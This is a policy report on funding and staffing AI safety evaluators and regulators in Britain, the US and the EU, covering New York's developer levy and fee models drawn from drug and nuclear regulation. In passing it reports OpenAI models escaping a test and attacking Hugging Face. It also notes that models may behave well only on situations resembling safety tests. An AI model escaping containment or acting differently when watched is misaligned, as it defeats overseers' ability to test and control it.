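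A vacant director's post can't be the whole explanation, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) was in a similar position. It had only an interim director, Adam Beaumont, in May 2026, and it kept publishing. On 26 October it posted two biology studies. One found that removing dangerous material from a protein model's training data worked as a safeguard, though further training might undo it. The other tested whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from published descriptions. If they can, restricting access to the originals achieves less. AISI also had a chief scientist, a research director and a chair, and ministers who wanted the work to be seen.

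CAISI may still be testing models and reporting its findings to officials. Private results can be useful, and AISI shares much of its own research only with government agencies and the companies concerned. But if CAISI publishes nothing, outside scientists can't find mistakes in its methods, buyers can't use its results to choose a safer product, and most members of Congress would have little evidence for judging whether an increase to $28 million had been worth it.

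Congress could also restrict CAISI in ways that a bigger budget would not fix. The House bill caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap but also withdrew it, saying the right number was not yet clear. If CAISI could afford more specialists than the cap allowed, it would have to spend the rest of the money on contractors or computing. Kratsios told the committee that such experts were hard to recruit on government pay, so pay rules could also limit hiring.

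### Testing by invitation

AISI's main weakness is legal. It was a directorate of DSIT, with no law of its own, and the Prime Minister could move it to another department by announcing the change. Eastern Eye notes that it neither approves nor bans models, and its early access still depends on the developers' consent.

Accounts differ on how much developers disclose to the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to The Star, AISI's researchers are not told how the leading models are trained. AISI says it has "privileged access" to developers' "development approaches". The agreements are not public, but both accounts could be true if some companies explain their general methods and not the details of a particular model. Those details can matter because a high score means less if the model saw the test questions during training, and good behaviour means less if the developer trained the model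 on situations that look like safety tests. An evaluator who can examine only the finished model may not be able to rule out either.

More money would not give AISI a right to this information. A developer could refuse to let AISI see a model whether AISI's budget was £60 million or £100 million. A developer could also cooperate but limit what AISI learned by sending the model late or leaving some safeguards on.

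The British government has been slow to use the law. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) described possible changes to a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament, mainly to protect hospitals and other essential services and to identify serious incidents and near misses. It did not propose a right to test models before release. It promised support for companies and researchers working on AI verification, with details to follow.

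There is a reasonable case for leaving things as they are. The major developers have all signed agreements with AISI, and some very good hackers attack their products for free. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told The New York Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". If the same team could get a company fined, the company might send the team's questions to its legal department first, and engineers might stop mentioning the weaknesses that worried them.

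That case depends on every important developer continuing to cooperate, even after a result that would cost it a great deal of money. A new company might not want to take part. One answer would be to give a separate regulator the power to demand access, which it would use only if a developer refused AISI, so nothing would change for companies that cooperate. Such a rule would be easiest to enforce against companies that sell in Britain, but most frontier developers are American and could delay releasing a new model there. AISI's access may also depend partly on the US government. The Cabinet Office said that the evaluations under way in October followed work with the developers and the US government.

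Money probably helps AISI indirectly, by paying for secure systems and skilled staff, which reassure companies that an unreleased model won't be leaked or misunderstood. But CAISI has also tested models before release, sometimes jointly with AISI, on a far smaller budget. CAISI is part of the US government, which regulates the companies' exports and buys their products, so they have strong reasons to keep its goodwill. A small country with a generous budget would have neither this influence nor AISI's early start.

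### Close to the head of government

In November AP reported that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to answer informally to a White House office. AP's sources were two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to AP's specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry. The administration has reason to want good news because it sees American AI as a source of national strength. In September, President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" without saying how anyone would check on them. An administration that disliked a developer could also publicise its bad results and keep quiet about a rival's. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told AP that the hope for such institutions was that nonpartisan or bipartisan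 experts would carry out policy.

Others argued that moving CAISI closer to the President could bring it prominence and perhaps funding. This is plausible because a small office inside NIST has little power to make intelligence agencies share what they know or to speed up security clearances. Someone in the White House can easily do both, and can also defend the $28 million request when the budget office wants savings.

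Britain offers a partial test, since AISI moved closer to the head of government in July. Leung was already both the Prime Minister's adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer. Three months after the move, the institute was promised £120 million. But in the same months, security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing increased the pressure on governments to act, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* pointed out. Ministers might well have promised the money even if AISI had not moved.

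The British government announced its move, and AISI was still publishing research three months later, whereas CAISI's new arrangement became known only because former officials talked to a reporter. CAISI had stopped publishing by August, and the request to report to the White House seems to have come later. The new arrangement therefore probably didn't cause the halt, which counts slightly against the critics, although the White House could have influenced CAISI before the arrangement was formalised. The arrangement does make CAISI less likely to resume publishing results that embarrass the administration.

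Congress could protect CAISI from some of this pressure at little cost. It could give the director a fixed term, so that firing the director within days would require a stated cause. It could also require CAISI to publish a summary of each evaluation by a deadline, except for details that would help an attacker. Neither measure would stop a determined White House, but failing to publish a report would break the law, and a congressional committee could pursue the breach.

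An evaluator also needs some independence from the companies it tests. Many of AISI's staff came from those companies, and some will go back. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining and missed a large gain when the company's value later soared. Under the October package, OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, more than the government's new money for AISI. The lab is a separate body, and free use of the best models will help its scientists. But the credits also give ministers something to lose if AISI publishes a damaging report about either company.

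## Who pays for enforcing the European Union's AI Act?

The European Union can order a developer to open a model for testing and fine the developer for refusing, which AISI and CAISI cannot do. Taxpayers fund most of the work. The EU budget pays for the AI Office, national governments pay for their own authorities, and companies pay for some checks on products before sale. The AI Act requires "adequate" resources at both levels but doesn't specify an amount, and many governments were late in setting up their authorities.

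| Checker | What it checks | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | General-purpose models, AI systems built on a model from the same company, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines | The EU budget |
| National authorities | Most other AI systems | National governments |
| Notified bodies (private testing and certification organisations) | Some high-risk systems and products before sale | The company that wants to sell the product |
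| European Data Protection Supervisor | AI used by EU institutions | The EU budget |

The AI Office therefore supervises OpenAI's own chatbot, while a Dutch authority supervises a recruitment tool that a small Dutch company builds on OpenAI's model. National authorities still supervise some AI systems made by the same company as the underlying model, such as those for critical infrastructure.

### Forty people for the frontier

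The Commission planned for an AI Office of more than 140 people from its first day in June 2024, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). About eight months later Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted around 85 staff, only about 30 of them working on the AI Act, and called for more than 200. In 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the 40 have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

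AISI's 100-plus technical staff should be compared with the AI Office's safety staff alone, because much of the office promotes AI instead of policing it. For example, one of its six units works on "excellence in AI and robotics". Counts of the safety staff differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36 in late July, and three days later the Commission presented its enforcement team of 38.

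The AI Office is part of a Commission department and has no separate budget like AISI's. Its costs fall under several lines of the EU budget. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the Act, estimates that 48 contract staff and seconded national experts would cost €4.86 million in 2027, or about €101,000 each. At that rate, 40 safety staff would cost about €4 million a year. AISI's £60 million also pays for research, computing and grants, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the AI Office is clearly doing its safety work with far less money.

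The Commission buys some of its testing expertise from outside. In 2025 it invited bids for six technical-help contracts, worth about €9 million in total over three years. Four covered particular dangers: chemical, biological and similar weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and manipulation. A fifth covered wider risks to society, and the sixth was for software to run tests on agents. Together the contracts come to roughly €3 million a year, and a single laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices would cost about half that.

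Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain. The think tank found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Adding 120 people at €101,000 each would cost about €12 million a year, a tiny share of the EU budget.

The AI Office may find it harder to recruit staff than to pay for them. When it had just over 125 staff, it planned to recruit another 35 by the end of that year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought the total to about 160, well above the figure Virkkunen later gave. The office has attracted some well-known researchers, including the safety unit's first member, Jan Brauner, who came from Oxford and RAND. But the full cost of a €101,000 post is about a third of the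 starting salary in many of Anthropic's advertisements for research engineers.

### New duties, old money

Parliament and the member states amended the Act in July 2026. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these rules now start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendments did not change the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, which began on 2 August 2026 as planned.

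The amendments also gave the AI Office much more work. It became the only enforcer of the Act for AI systems made by the same company as their underlying model, and for AI in very large platforms and search engines. ChatGPT now falls into both groups, since the Commission has designated it a very large search engine. The office can inspect premises, copy records and question staff. If a national authority asks it to investigate one of these systems, it has at most four months to say whether it will act.

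In its proposal, the European Commission estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time posts, more than the whole safety unit has. It expected to fill 15 by moving existing staff and 38 by hiring, at a total cost of €4.1 million in 2026 and €7.7 million in 2027. Most of the money would come from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund that helps spread digital technology, including AI. The Commission would therefore pay for the extra supervision mainly by taking money from its own AI projects. That is quicker than winning a bigger budget, but the supervisors would have to compete with those projects for money again in later years.

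The estimate relied mostly on temporary staff. Of the 53 posts, 43 were for contract agents, five for experts on loan from national governments and five for permanent officials or temporary staff in the Commission's regular posts. A case against a developer could easily outlast the contract of the person who understands it best. Parliament and the member states seem to have seen a problem with temporary staffing, because the preamble to the final law asks for "a sufficient number of permanent personnel" with technical expertise.

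A new paragraph in Article 64 says that the office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". Parliament and the member states still decide the amount each year, within a seven-year plan that ends in 2027. Like an American authorisation, the paragraph provides no money, but it gives the office's supporters an argument in budget negotiations.

Companies pay a small part of the cost. The EU charges large online platforms a yearly fee for their supervision, but the AI Act has no equivalent. When the AI Office finds that an AI system it supervises doesn't comply, it can reclaim the full cost of its work on that case, including staff time. If it opens four investigations at €500,000 each and finds a breach in one, it can recover €500,000, and taxpayers pay the other €1.5 million. The Office also has to hire the investigators before it knows whether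 it will recover anything. Fines for these systems go into the general EU budget, so they don't pay for further investigations.

### The first four months

The AI Office began enforcement by sending formal requests to model providers in August. All recipients had to answer questions about their general duties, and those whose models pose a systemic risk also had to answer questions about testing, incidents and security. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, described the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The requests suggested that the office now expected companies to have their documents ready, and to have either signed the EU's code of practice or found another way to comply.

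By then the office had also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise on model testing.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Voss said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. It also summarises a New York Times investigation, based on more than 20 interviews, which found that limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement. But the investigation also points to a legal gap that more funding would not close, even if it paid for a safety unit of 160. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether it covered the OpenAI models that escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face in July.

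Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* quotes a Commission official promising a "constructive dialogue" with developers. The Commission may have chosen this approach because companies often fix problems faster when they aren't being sued, or because its office has few investigators and dialogue requires the fewest. Four months of enforcement are too little to tell the two explanations apart.

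### Article 70: enough money, but how much?

Article 70 of the Act requires each member state to give its authorities "adequate technical, financial and human resources". These must include enough permanently available staff with expertise in AI, data, privacy, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety, and the relevant standards and laws. If each of the 27 countries hired one specialist in each of these seven fields, they would need 189 people in total. At the AI Office's rate, these specialists would cost only about €19 million a year, but many countries would be looking for the same kinds of expert at the same time.

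Governments must review their authorities' needs every year. They also had to report to the Commission by 2 August 2025 on their authorities' money and staff, including their own assessment of whether these were adequate, and must do so again every two years. The Commission passes the reports to a board of national representatives, which can discuss them and make recommendations. The Commission could take a government to the EU's Court of Justice for breaking Article 70, but it would have to show that a budget was inadequate, and the law gives no figure to compare it with.

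Many governments missed an easier deadline, 2 August 2025, for appointing their authorities and telling the Commission which one would act as the single point of contact. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had given the Commission a contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 cites. This is a rough measure, because a country can have a working authority and be slow with the paperwork, or name a contact point that has no staff. But the problem remained in August, when national authorities had to start enforcing the Act's bans and its new rules on labelling AI content. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) said that effective enforcement would depend on governments properly designating these authorities and giving them adequate resources.

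The July amendments postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by a year for AI in regulated products. The two main reasons they give are that technical standards and national authorities were late. Under OpenAI's proposal for CAISI, a shortage of evaluators would let individual models through without a check. In Europe, a shortage of authorities helped to delay the rules for all companies, careful or not, even in countries that had set up their authorities on time.

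Countries have chosen different ways to organise the work, which makes their spending hard to compare:

- **Spain** created a new agency, AESIA, in A Coruña, with an initial budget of €5 million.
- **The Netherlands** gave its data-protection authority €1 million in 2023 to coordinate the supervision of algorithms, rising to €3.6 million a year by 2026.
- **Germany** chose its existing network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, as the main authority, with other regulators keeping the products they already supervise.
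- **Ireland** had named 15 existing bodies by September 2025 and planned a central AI office to coordinate them.

At €100,000 per post, the Spanish money would pay for 50 people for a year and the Dutch money for 36, if spent entirely on staff. Both decisions came before the final Act, and the Dutch sum covers algorithms in general, so neither sum is an estimate of what Article 70 requires.

Under the German and Irish approach, a medicines regulator already knows how hospitals use medical devices and needs to learn only about the AI in them. But the approach also makes underfunding easier to hide, because an existing regulator with a new duty and the same budget simply has less time for everything, which attracts less attention than a new agency with no money. Each authority must also put sufficient resources into a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies try out AI systems under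 supervision. The July amendments postponed the deadline for sandboxes to August 2027, and countries may share one. Running a sandbox can take staff away from enforcement, since the people able to do it are often the same people who could investigate complaints.

### What happened with data protection

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has imposed a similar duty since May 2018. It requires every member state to give its data-protection authority the people, money, premises and equipment "necessary for the effective performance of its tasks".

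Three years later, the authorities' joint body, the European Data Protection Board, surveyed them, and more than four-fifths said they did not have enough resources. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights heard similar complaints when it interviewed the authorities' staff for a 2024 report. Regulators have an interest in asking for more money, but outside evidence also suggested a shortage. In 2020 the browser company Brave found that half the national authorities had budgets of €5 million or less, and that only five had more than ten technology specialists. Brave competes with Google and wanted tougher enforcement against it, but anyone could check its staff counts. Brave asked the Commission to act against the governments for breaking the funding rule.

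The shortage mattered most in Ireland. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its European headquarters leads any cross-border investigation of that company, and Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok all have theirs in Ireland. Irish taxpayers were therefore paying to protect the privacy of people across Europe from companies that brought Ireland jobs and tax revenue. The Irish authority had a budget of less than €2 million in 2014.

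On the day the GDPR took effect, the privacy group noyb filed complaints that Facebook and Instagram were forcing users to accept the processing of their data. Ireland's regulator announced its decision in January 2023, more than four and a half years later, and fined Meta €390 million. Frontier developers now replace their leading models within months. If a case about one of those models took as long, few people would still be using the model by the time of the decision.

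But a lack of money doesn't explain the whole delay. The Irish regulator's budget had already grown several times over by 2018, and reached about €28 million in 2024. Much of the time in the Meta case went on a dispute between regulators. Ireland had accepted Meta's main legal argument and proposed a far smaller fine, and the European board overruled it. More investigators might have produced the Irish draft sooner without making the other countries agree with it. Ireland's largest fines came after its budget grew, but cases that began in 2018 would have reached a decision around then anyway.

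The AI Act avoids Ireland's problem under the GDPR for frontier models, where it would do most harm. The AI Office supervises these models for the whole EU, so no single country has to pay for investigating a developer because it has an office there. For other AI systems, a national authority can act against a product on its own market without waiting for the country where the company is based. The Act also requires governments to report on their authorities' resources, which the GDPR did not. Yet a government that wants to save money can still underfund its AI authority, and the people most affected will be those who use AI systems in that country.

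### One laboratory for 27 countries?

Few national authorities could afford their own testing laboratory. Article 84 requires the Commission to designate one or more shared "Union AI testing support structures", which would test AI systems for national authorities, develop new methods and give independent technical advice. This arrangement is based on a 2019 product safety law, under which the Commission can designate a public laboratory to test goods such as toys or electronics for several countries.

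If each of the 27 countries built its own institute like the hypothetical one costed earlier, at $20.1 million a year, the total would be about $543 million a year. If they shared one, each would pay an average of about $0.7 million. No small country would build such an institute alone, so in practice the choice for small countries is between sharing a laboratory and having none. With a shared laboratory, a company would also not have to explain the same system to several teams.

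Article 84 has applied only since August 2026 and sets no deadline, and the Commission seems to have made little use of it so far. When the Commission described the scientific support available to enforcers that month, it listed the panel of 60 experts and the AI Office's new adviser, but no testing structure. National authorities can consult the panel, and the July amendments cap what they pay for its experts at the rate the Commission pays. That gives a small country access to advice, but an expert paid by the day can't replace a laboratory with computers, test sets and staff who know how to use them.

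The EU has been quicker to build test centres for industry. Since 2023, the EU and its member states have committed more than €220 million over five years to centres where companies can try out AI for farming, health care, manufacturing and cities. An authority could use the centres' equipment and engineers. But the centres exist to help companies bring products to market, so an authority would want to know whether the people testing a product had also helped to improve it.

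### Checks that the seller pays for

For decades, manufacturers of lifts, medical devices and other products have paid notified bodies, which national authorities approve, to check and certify their products before sale. The AI Act extends this system to some high-risk AI, but developers of recruitment or exam-marking systems check their own work. Under the Act, notified bodies mainly check some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and products like medical devices whose own laws already require an outside check. Frontier models do not need a notified body's approval before release.

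When a system under the AI Office's supervision needs an outside check, the Commission will delegate it to a notified body, and the company will pay that body directly. The public still pays to approve and supervise the notified bodies.

Fees from companies don't guarantee enough checkers. After the EU tightened its rules for medical devices in 2017, there were too few approved bodies to recertify all the products on the market, even though manufacturers were willing to pay. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines by several years to prevent shortages in hospitals.

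The July amendments are meant to avoid a repeat. Notified bodies that already certify other products may assess the AI in them for 18 months, but must apply for full approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This deadline is about six months before the rules for AI in products begin, so national authorities will have little time to assess the applications. An understaffed authority could then delay companies that are willing and able to pay for a check.

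## Can developers be charged for the office that regulates them?

A government can charge frontier developers for the cost of supervising them, and New York will start doing so in 2027. Drug companies and nuclear plant operators have paid such charges, called levies, for decades. A levy spares taxpayers this cost, but legislators usually still have to authorize the regulator to spend the money. The government must also decide how to divide the cost among a few companies, which may sue over their shares.

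### New York's new office

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs.

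The final version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), provides that large developers "shall be assessed in pro rata shares by the department" for the direct and indirect costs of administering the law. "Pro rata" means in proportion, but the Act does not say in proportion to what. The office can settle this by writing a rule. The department has done something similar for virtual-currency companies, whose assessments began with a 2022 budget bill, LegiScan's *NY A09008*. In April 2023, about a year after the budget passed, the department adopted a rule for dividing those costs.

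Most of the new office's work is receiving and reading documents. Developers must report serious safety incidents to it within 72 hours. Large developers must also send it confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from using their own models internally. The office must review every incident report from a developer, publish a list of registered companies and, from 2028, report to the governor and legislature each year. Ten people could perhaps do this. At the $300,000 per employee assumed earlier, they would cost $3 million a year.

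The Act does not require the office to test models. If the department built a testing laboratory and charged developers for it, a developer could argue that testing was not a cost of administering the law. The office can adopt rules requiring more reporting, but that power falls well short of authority to run its own evaluations.

The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that lawmakers originally set these limits ten times as high. The office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a developer that fails to file its statement or correct false information in it. If a developer doesn't pay its assessments, the office can add a penalty equal to the debt. A company that filed nothing for a year and owed $4 million in assessments would face $365,000 in daily penalties.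 If the penalty for nonpayment comes on top of the debt, as the wording suggests, the company would also owe $8 million, made up of the original $4 million and an equal penalty.

The office hired its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It opened its registration portal on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later the Attorney General announced a separate AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). It is unclear whether the levy can pay for that unit too.

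The Act sets no budget for the office, and a department normally needs an appropriation in the state budget before it can spend money from assessments. The office also had to start work before any developer owed it money. An existing department can lend staff and rooms to a new office until the first payments arrive, but a new agency would not have that support.

### Dividing $20 million among five companies

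Suppose New York wanted a testing institute like the hypothetical one described earlier, which would cost about $20 million a year, and five developers had to pay for it. One of them, Company C, is the AI arm of a group with $400 billion in revenue, most of it from other businesses. The other four sell only AI.

| Company | AI revenue | Equal shares | By AI revenue | By group revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
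| A | $60 billion | $4 million | $12 million | $2.4 million |
| B | $30 billion | $4 million | $6 million | $1.2 million |
| C | $6 billion | $4 million | $1.2 million | $16.2 million |
| D | $3 billion | $4 million | $0.6 million | $0.12 million |
| E | $1 billion | $4 million | $0.2 million | $0.04 million |

If the department divided the bill equally, each company's share would be 0.4% of E's revenue but less than 0.01% of A's. If it divided the bill by AI revenue, every company would pay 0.02%, or less than half a cent from a $20 monthly subscription. The companies could easily afford either. But C's bill would be more than 13 times as high if the department counted the whole group's revenue, and C would have good reason to challenge that decision in court.

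Group revenue is easier to check, because accountants already audit it, and the Act counts affiliates' revenue when deciding which developers are large. AI revenue is fairer, but a group that puts AI into its search engine or office software could argue for almost any figure. The department could also charge by the hours its staff spend on each company, but a developer that reported many incidents would then pay more, which would give it a reason to report fewer. Revenue is probably the best basis if the rule clearly specifies whose revenue counts.

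### California and Illinois

California's SB 53 has no levy, so AI work at the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General's office has to compete for money with wildfires, earthquakes and other lawsuits. Morrison Foerster point out that California also has no equivalent of New York's disclosure filing. The state would therefore need to identify the large developers before it could bill them.

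New York's law requires the state to charge developers, but Illinois's SB 315 only allows it, so companies could press the Illinois emergency management agency to charge less. Developers in Illinois will also pay directly for yearly audits, which IAPP's *A View from DC* describes as the law's main distinguishing feature, so the state won't have to fund as much checking itself.

A company that operates in both states may pay two offices to read much the same documents. This duplication is cheap if each office costs $3 million, but it would become expensive if several states each built a $20 million institute, and the states would do better to share one.

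### Two bills in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year, ten times CAISI's present budget, for three years. CAISI could also have charged fees to large developers and to independent verification organisations, which are private bodies it would license to check the developers. The fees could not have exceeded CAISI's costs.

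Congress would still have had to appropriate the $100 million, but the fees would have gone into a separate fund that the director could spend "without further appropriation and without fiscal year limitation". CAISI could therefore have hired people even if Congress appropriated nothing, once it had set the fees by a formal rule. The draft would also have let CAISI pay technical experts up to the Vice President's salary, a little under $300,000, and removed a limit of 15 such experts at NIST, its parent agency. But CAISI's legal basis would have expired after three years, making it hard to promise permanent jobs.

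The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the two representatives introduced on 23 July, dropped almost all of this. It does not mention CAISI. It assigns the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post created only by one line in the definitions. The bill authorises no money and gives the Under Secretary no special power over hiring or pay.

The bill would give the Under Secretary's office almost no income of its own. The Under Secretary would have to charge large developers a fee, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them, so the fee could not pay for writing rules, licensing verifiers or reviewing incident reports. The bill also has no provision letting the Under Secretary keep the fee, and US agencies must generally hand the money they receive to the Treasury unless a law allows otherwise. Congress could still fund the office, since it often appropriates money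 without a prior authorisation.

The office would have a lot of work. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary would have to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, rules for licensing verifiers, and criteria for when a changed model or framework needs new disclosures. Each applicant for a licence would submit a plan that includes its testing methods and its staff's qualifications, and the Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete, so the office would need staff who know the latest methods.

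Only "very large" developers would need a licensed verifier. These are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards were adequate. The requirement to have a verifier would begin up to a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one able to take on a client, so it would never begin if the office never had the staff to license one.

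The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary renewed it with a new finding. Keeping a model off the market for a year would take a provisional order, a final order and three renewals. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to defend the provisional order with evidence, and the new office would be the obvious source of it.

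The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in these areas. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says this clause is aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Congress could therefore displace an office that developers must pay for in favor of one that has no assured funding.

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced and was still pending in early September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). None of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The sponsors still have time to add the funding, and their June draft already contains most of the wording they would need.

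### Drug reviews: faster decisions in return for fees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged companies for reviewing new drugs since Congress passed a law allowing it in 1992. In the 2026 fiscal year, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. Companies also pay a yearly fee of about $440,000 for most approved prescription products. Fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs.

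The money made reviews much faster. The FDA hired hundreds of extra reviewers, and the GAO found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Companies had accepted the fees in return for review deadlines. The FDA now aims to decide on 90% of standard applications within about ten months of accepting them.

Those deadlines may make drug approvals less reliable. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. If the pattern is real, the deadlines are a more likely cause than the fees, but the FDA negotiates both with the industry every five years, before Congress renews the law. An AI office that let developers negotiate its deadlines in return for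 funding could face the same deadline pressure on every release.

Fee income is fairly stable, because about four-fifths of it comes from the yearly charges, which don't depend on how many applications arrive. But the FDA still needs Congress's permission to collect the fees. During the government shutdown that began in October 2025, it kept reviewing drugs with fees it already held but could not accept new applications that required a fee.

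### Nuclear plants: nearly the whole budget

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, apart from some activities that Congress excludes. In recent years the budget has been about $940 million, and fees have covered more than four-fifths of it. An operating reactor pays a yearly fee of a little over $5 million. The NRC also bills companies about $300 an hour for work on their own applications and inspections.

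Hourly billing gives the NRC no financial reason to finish quickly. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to set deadlines for its reviews and to enforce them by capping the hourly fees it could recover, so the NRC would bear the cost of any overrun. The cap should discourage delay, but it could also discourage staff from asking further questions about a reactor that worries them.

The fee also depends on how many reactors share the costs. The United States had 104 operating reactors in 2012 and has about 94 now. If the shared costs had stayed at $500 million, this decline alone would have raised each reactor's fee from $4.8 million to $5.3 million. Congress has since limited the yearly fee per reactor, which protects the remaining plants but leaves the NRC to find savings if many more close.

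Fees have not made the NRC independent of politics. Congress still approves its budget every year, and President Trump fired one of its commissioners in June 2025. Fees also don't seem to be the main way the industry influences the NRC. In late 2001 NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down early for an inspection, but they let it run for several more weeks. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that they did this largely to limit the owner's financial losses. When the plant shut down, workers found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The owner had to pay its fee whatever the NRC decided, so a regulator funded by taxes might have made the same mistake.

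### Online platforms: the right fee set the wrong way

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the Commission charges very large online platforms and search engines for the estimated cost of supervising them. Each service's share depends mainly on its number of users in the EU, and no company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit from the year before. The first bills, for 2023, totalled about €45 million.

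The Commission named the first large platforms in April 2023 and set their fees that November, but it did not issue its first fine under the law, €120 million against X, until December 2025.

Meta and TikTok challenged their fees in court. On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them, because the Commission had put its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The court said the method was an essential part of the fee and belonged in a delegated act, which Parliament and the member states can block. The court did not order an immediate refund. The Commission had up to a year after the judgment became final to adopt the method properly, and the fees stayed in force in the meantime.

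New York's undefined "pro rata shares" could lead to a similar dispute, although a state court would apply different law. The department can reduce the risk by setting a formula in a formal rule before it sends any bills. The legislature could reduce it further by writing the formula into the Act.

Meta also complained that companies with losses paid nothing, however many users they had, while profitable ones paid more to make up the difference. Amazon, for example, made a loss in 2022, so its fee for the first year was capped at zero. A frontier developer can have billions in revenue and still make a loss because it spends even more on data centres. A levy based on profit would exempt it while it was training its largest models, so revenue is a better basis for AI.

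### Answers to the objections

If only five companies pay, the office could lose much of its income when one fails, merges or refuses to pay. In the example based on AI revenue, A pays 60% of the bill. The office could build a reserve by charging $2 million more than it needs each year for five years. The resulting $10 million would replace A's payments for ten months, enough time to recalculate the other shares or sue.

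A large payer is more dangerous if it can choose another regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks could change regulators by changing their type of charter, and the Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from the banks it supervised. Washington Mutual provided more than a tenth of the office's income. The office supervised it weakly until the bank failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office. New York's levy avoids this problem if developers can't avoid it by registering in another state. The levy applies to any large developer whose frontier model operates in New York, so a company would have to give up customers there to avoid paying.

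A flat fee could burden new companies most. A developer whose revenue had just passed $500 million would owe $4 million under equal shares, or 0.8% of its revenue, while a slightly smaller rival would owe nothing. The department could instead base the fee only on revenue above $500 million. Then a company just above that threshold would pay almost nothing, and E, with $1 billion, would pay about $100,000. Other regulators make similar allowances. The FDA can waive the fee for a small company's first application, and the NRC charges developers of advanced reactors about half its usual hourly rate.

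The *FRONTIER Act* takes another approach to small firms by defining a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Supporters argue in a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that basing coverage on research and development spending leaves smaller innovators free to build new technology. The definition would also include a company that was training a dangerous model but had sold little, which New York's revenue test would miss. A legislature could use spending to decide who must register and revenue to decide how much each company pays.

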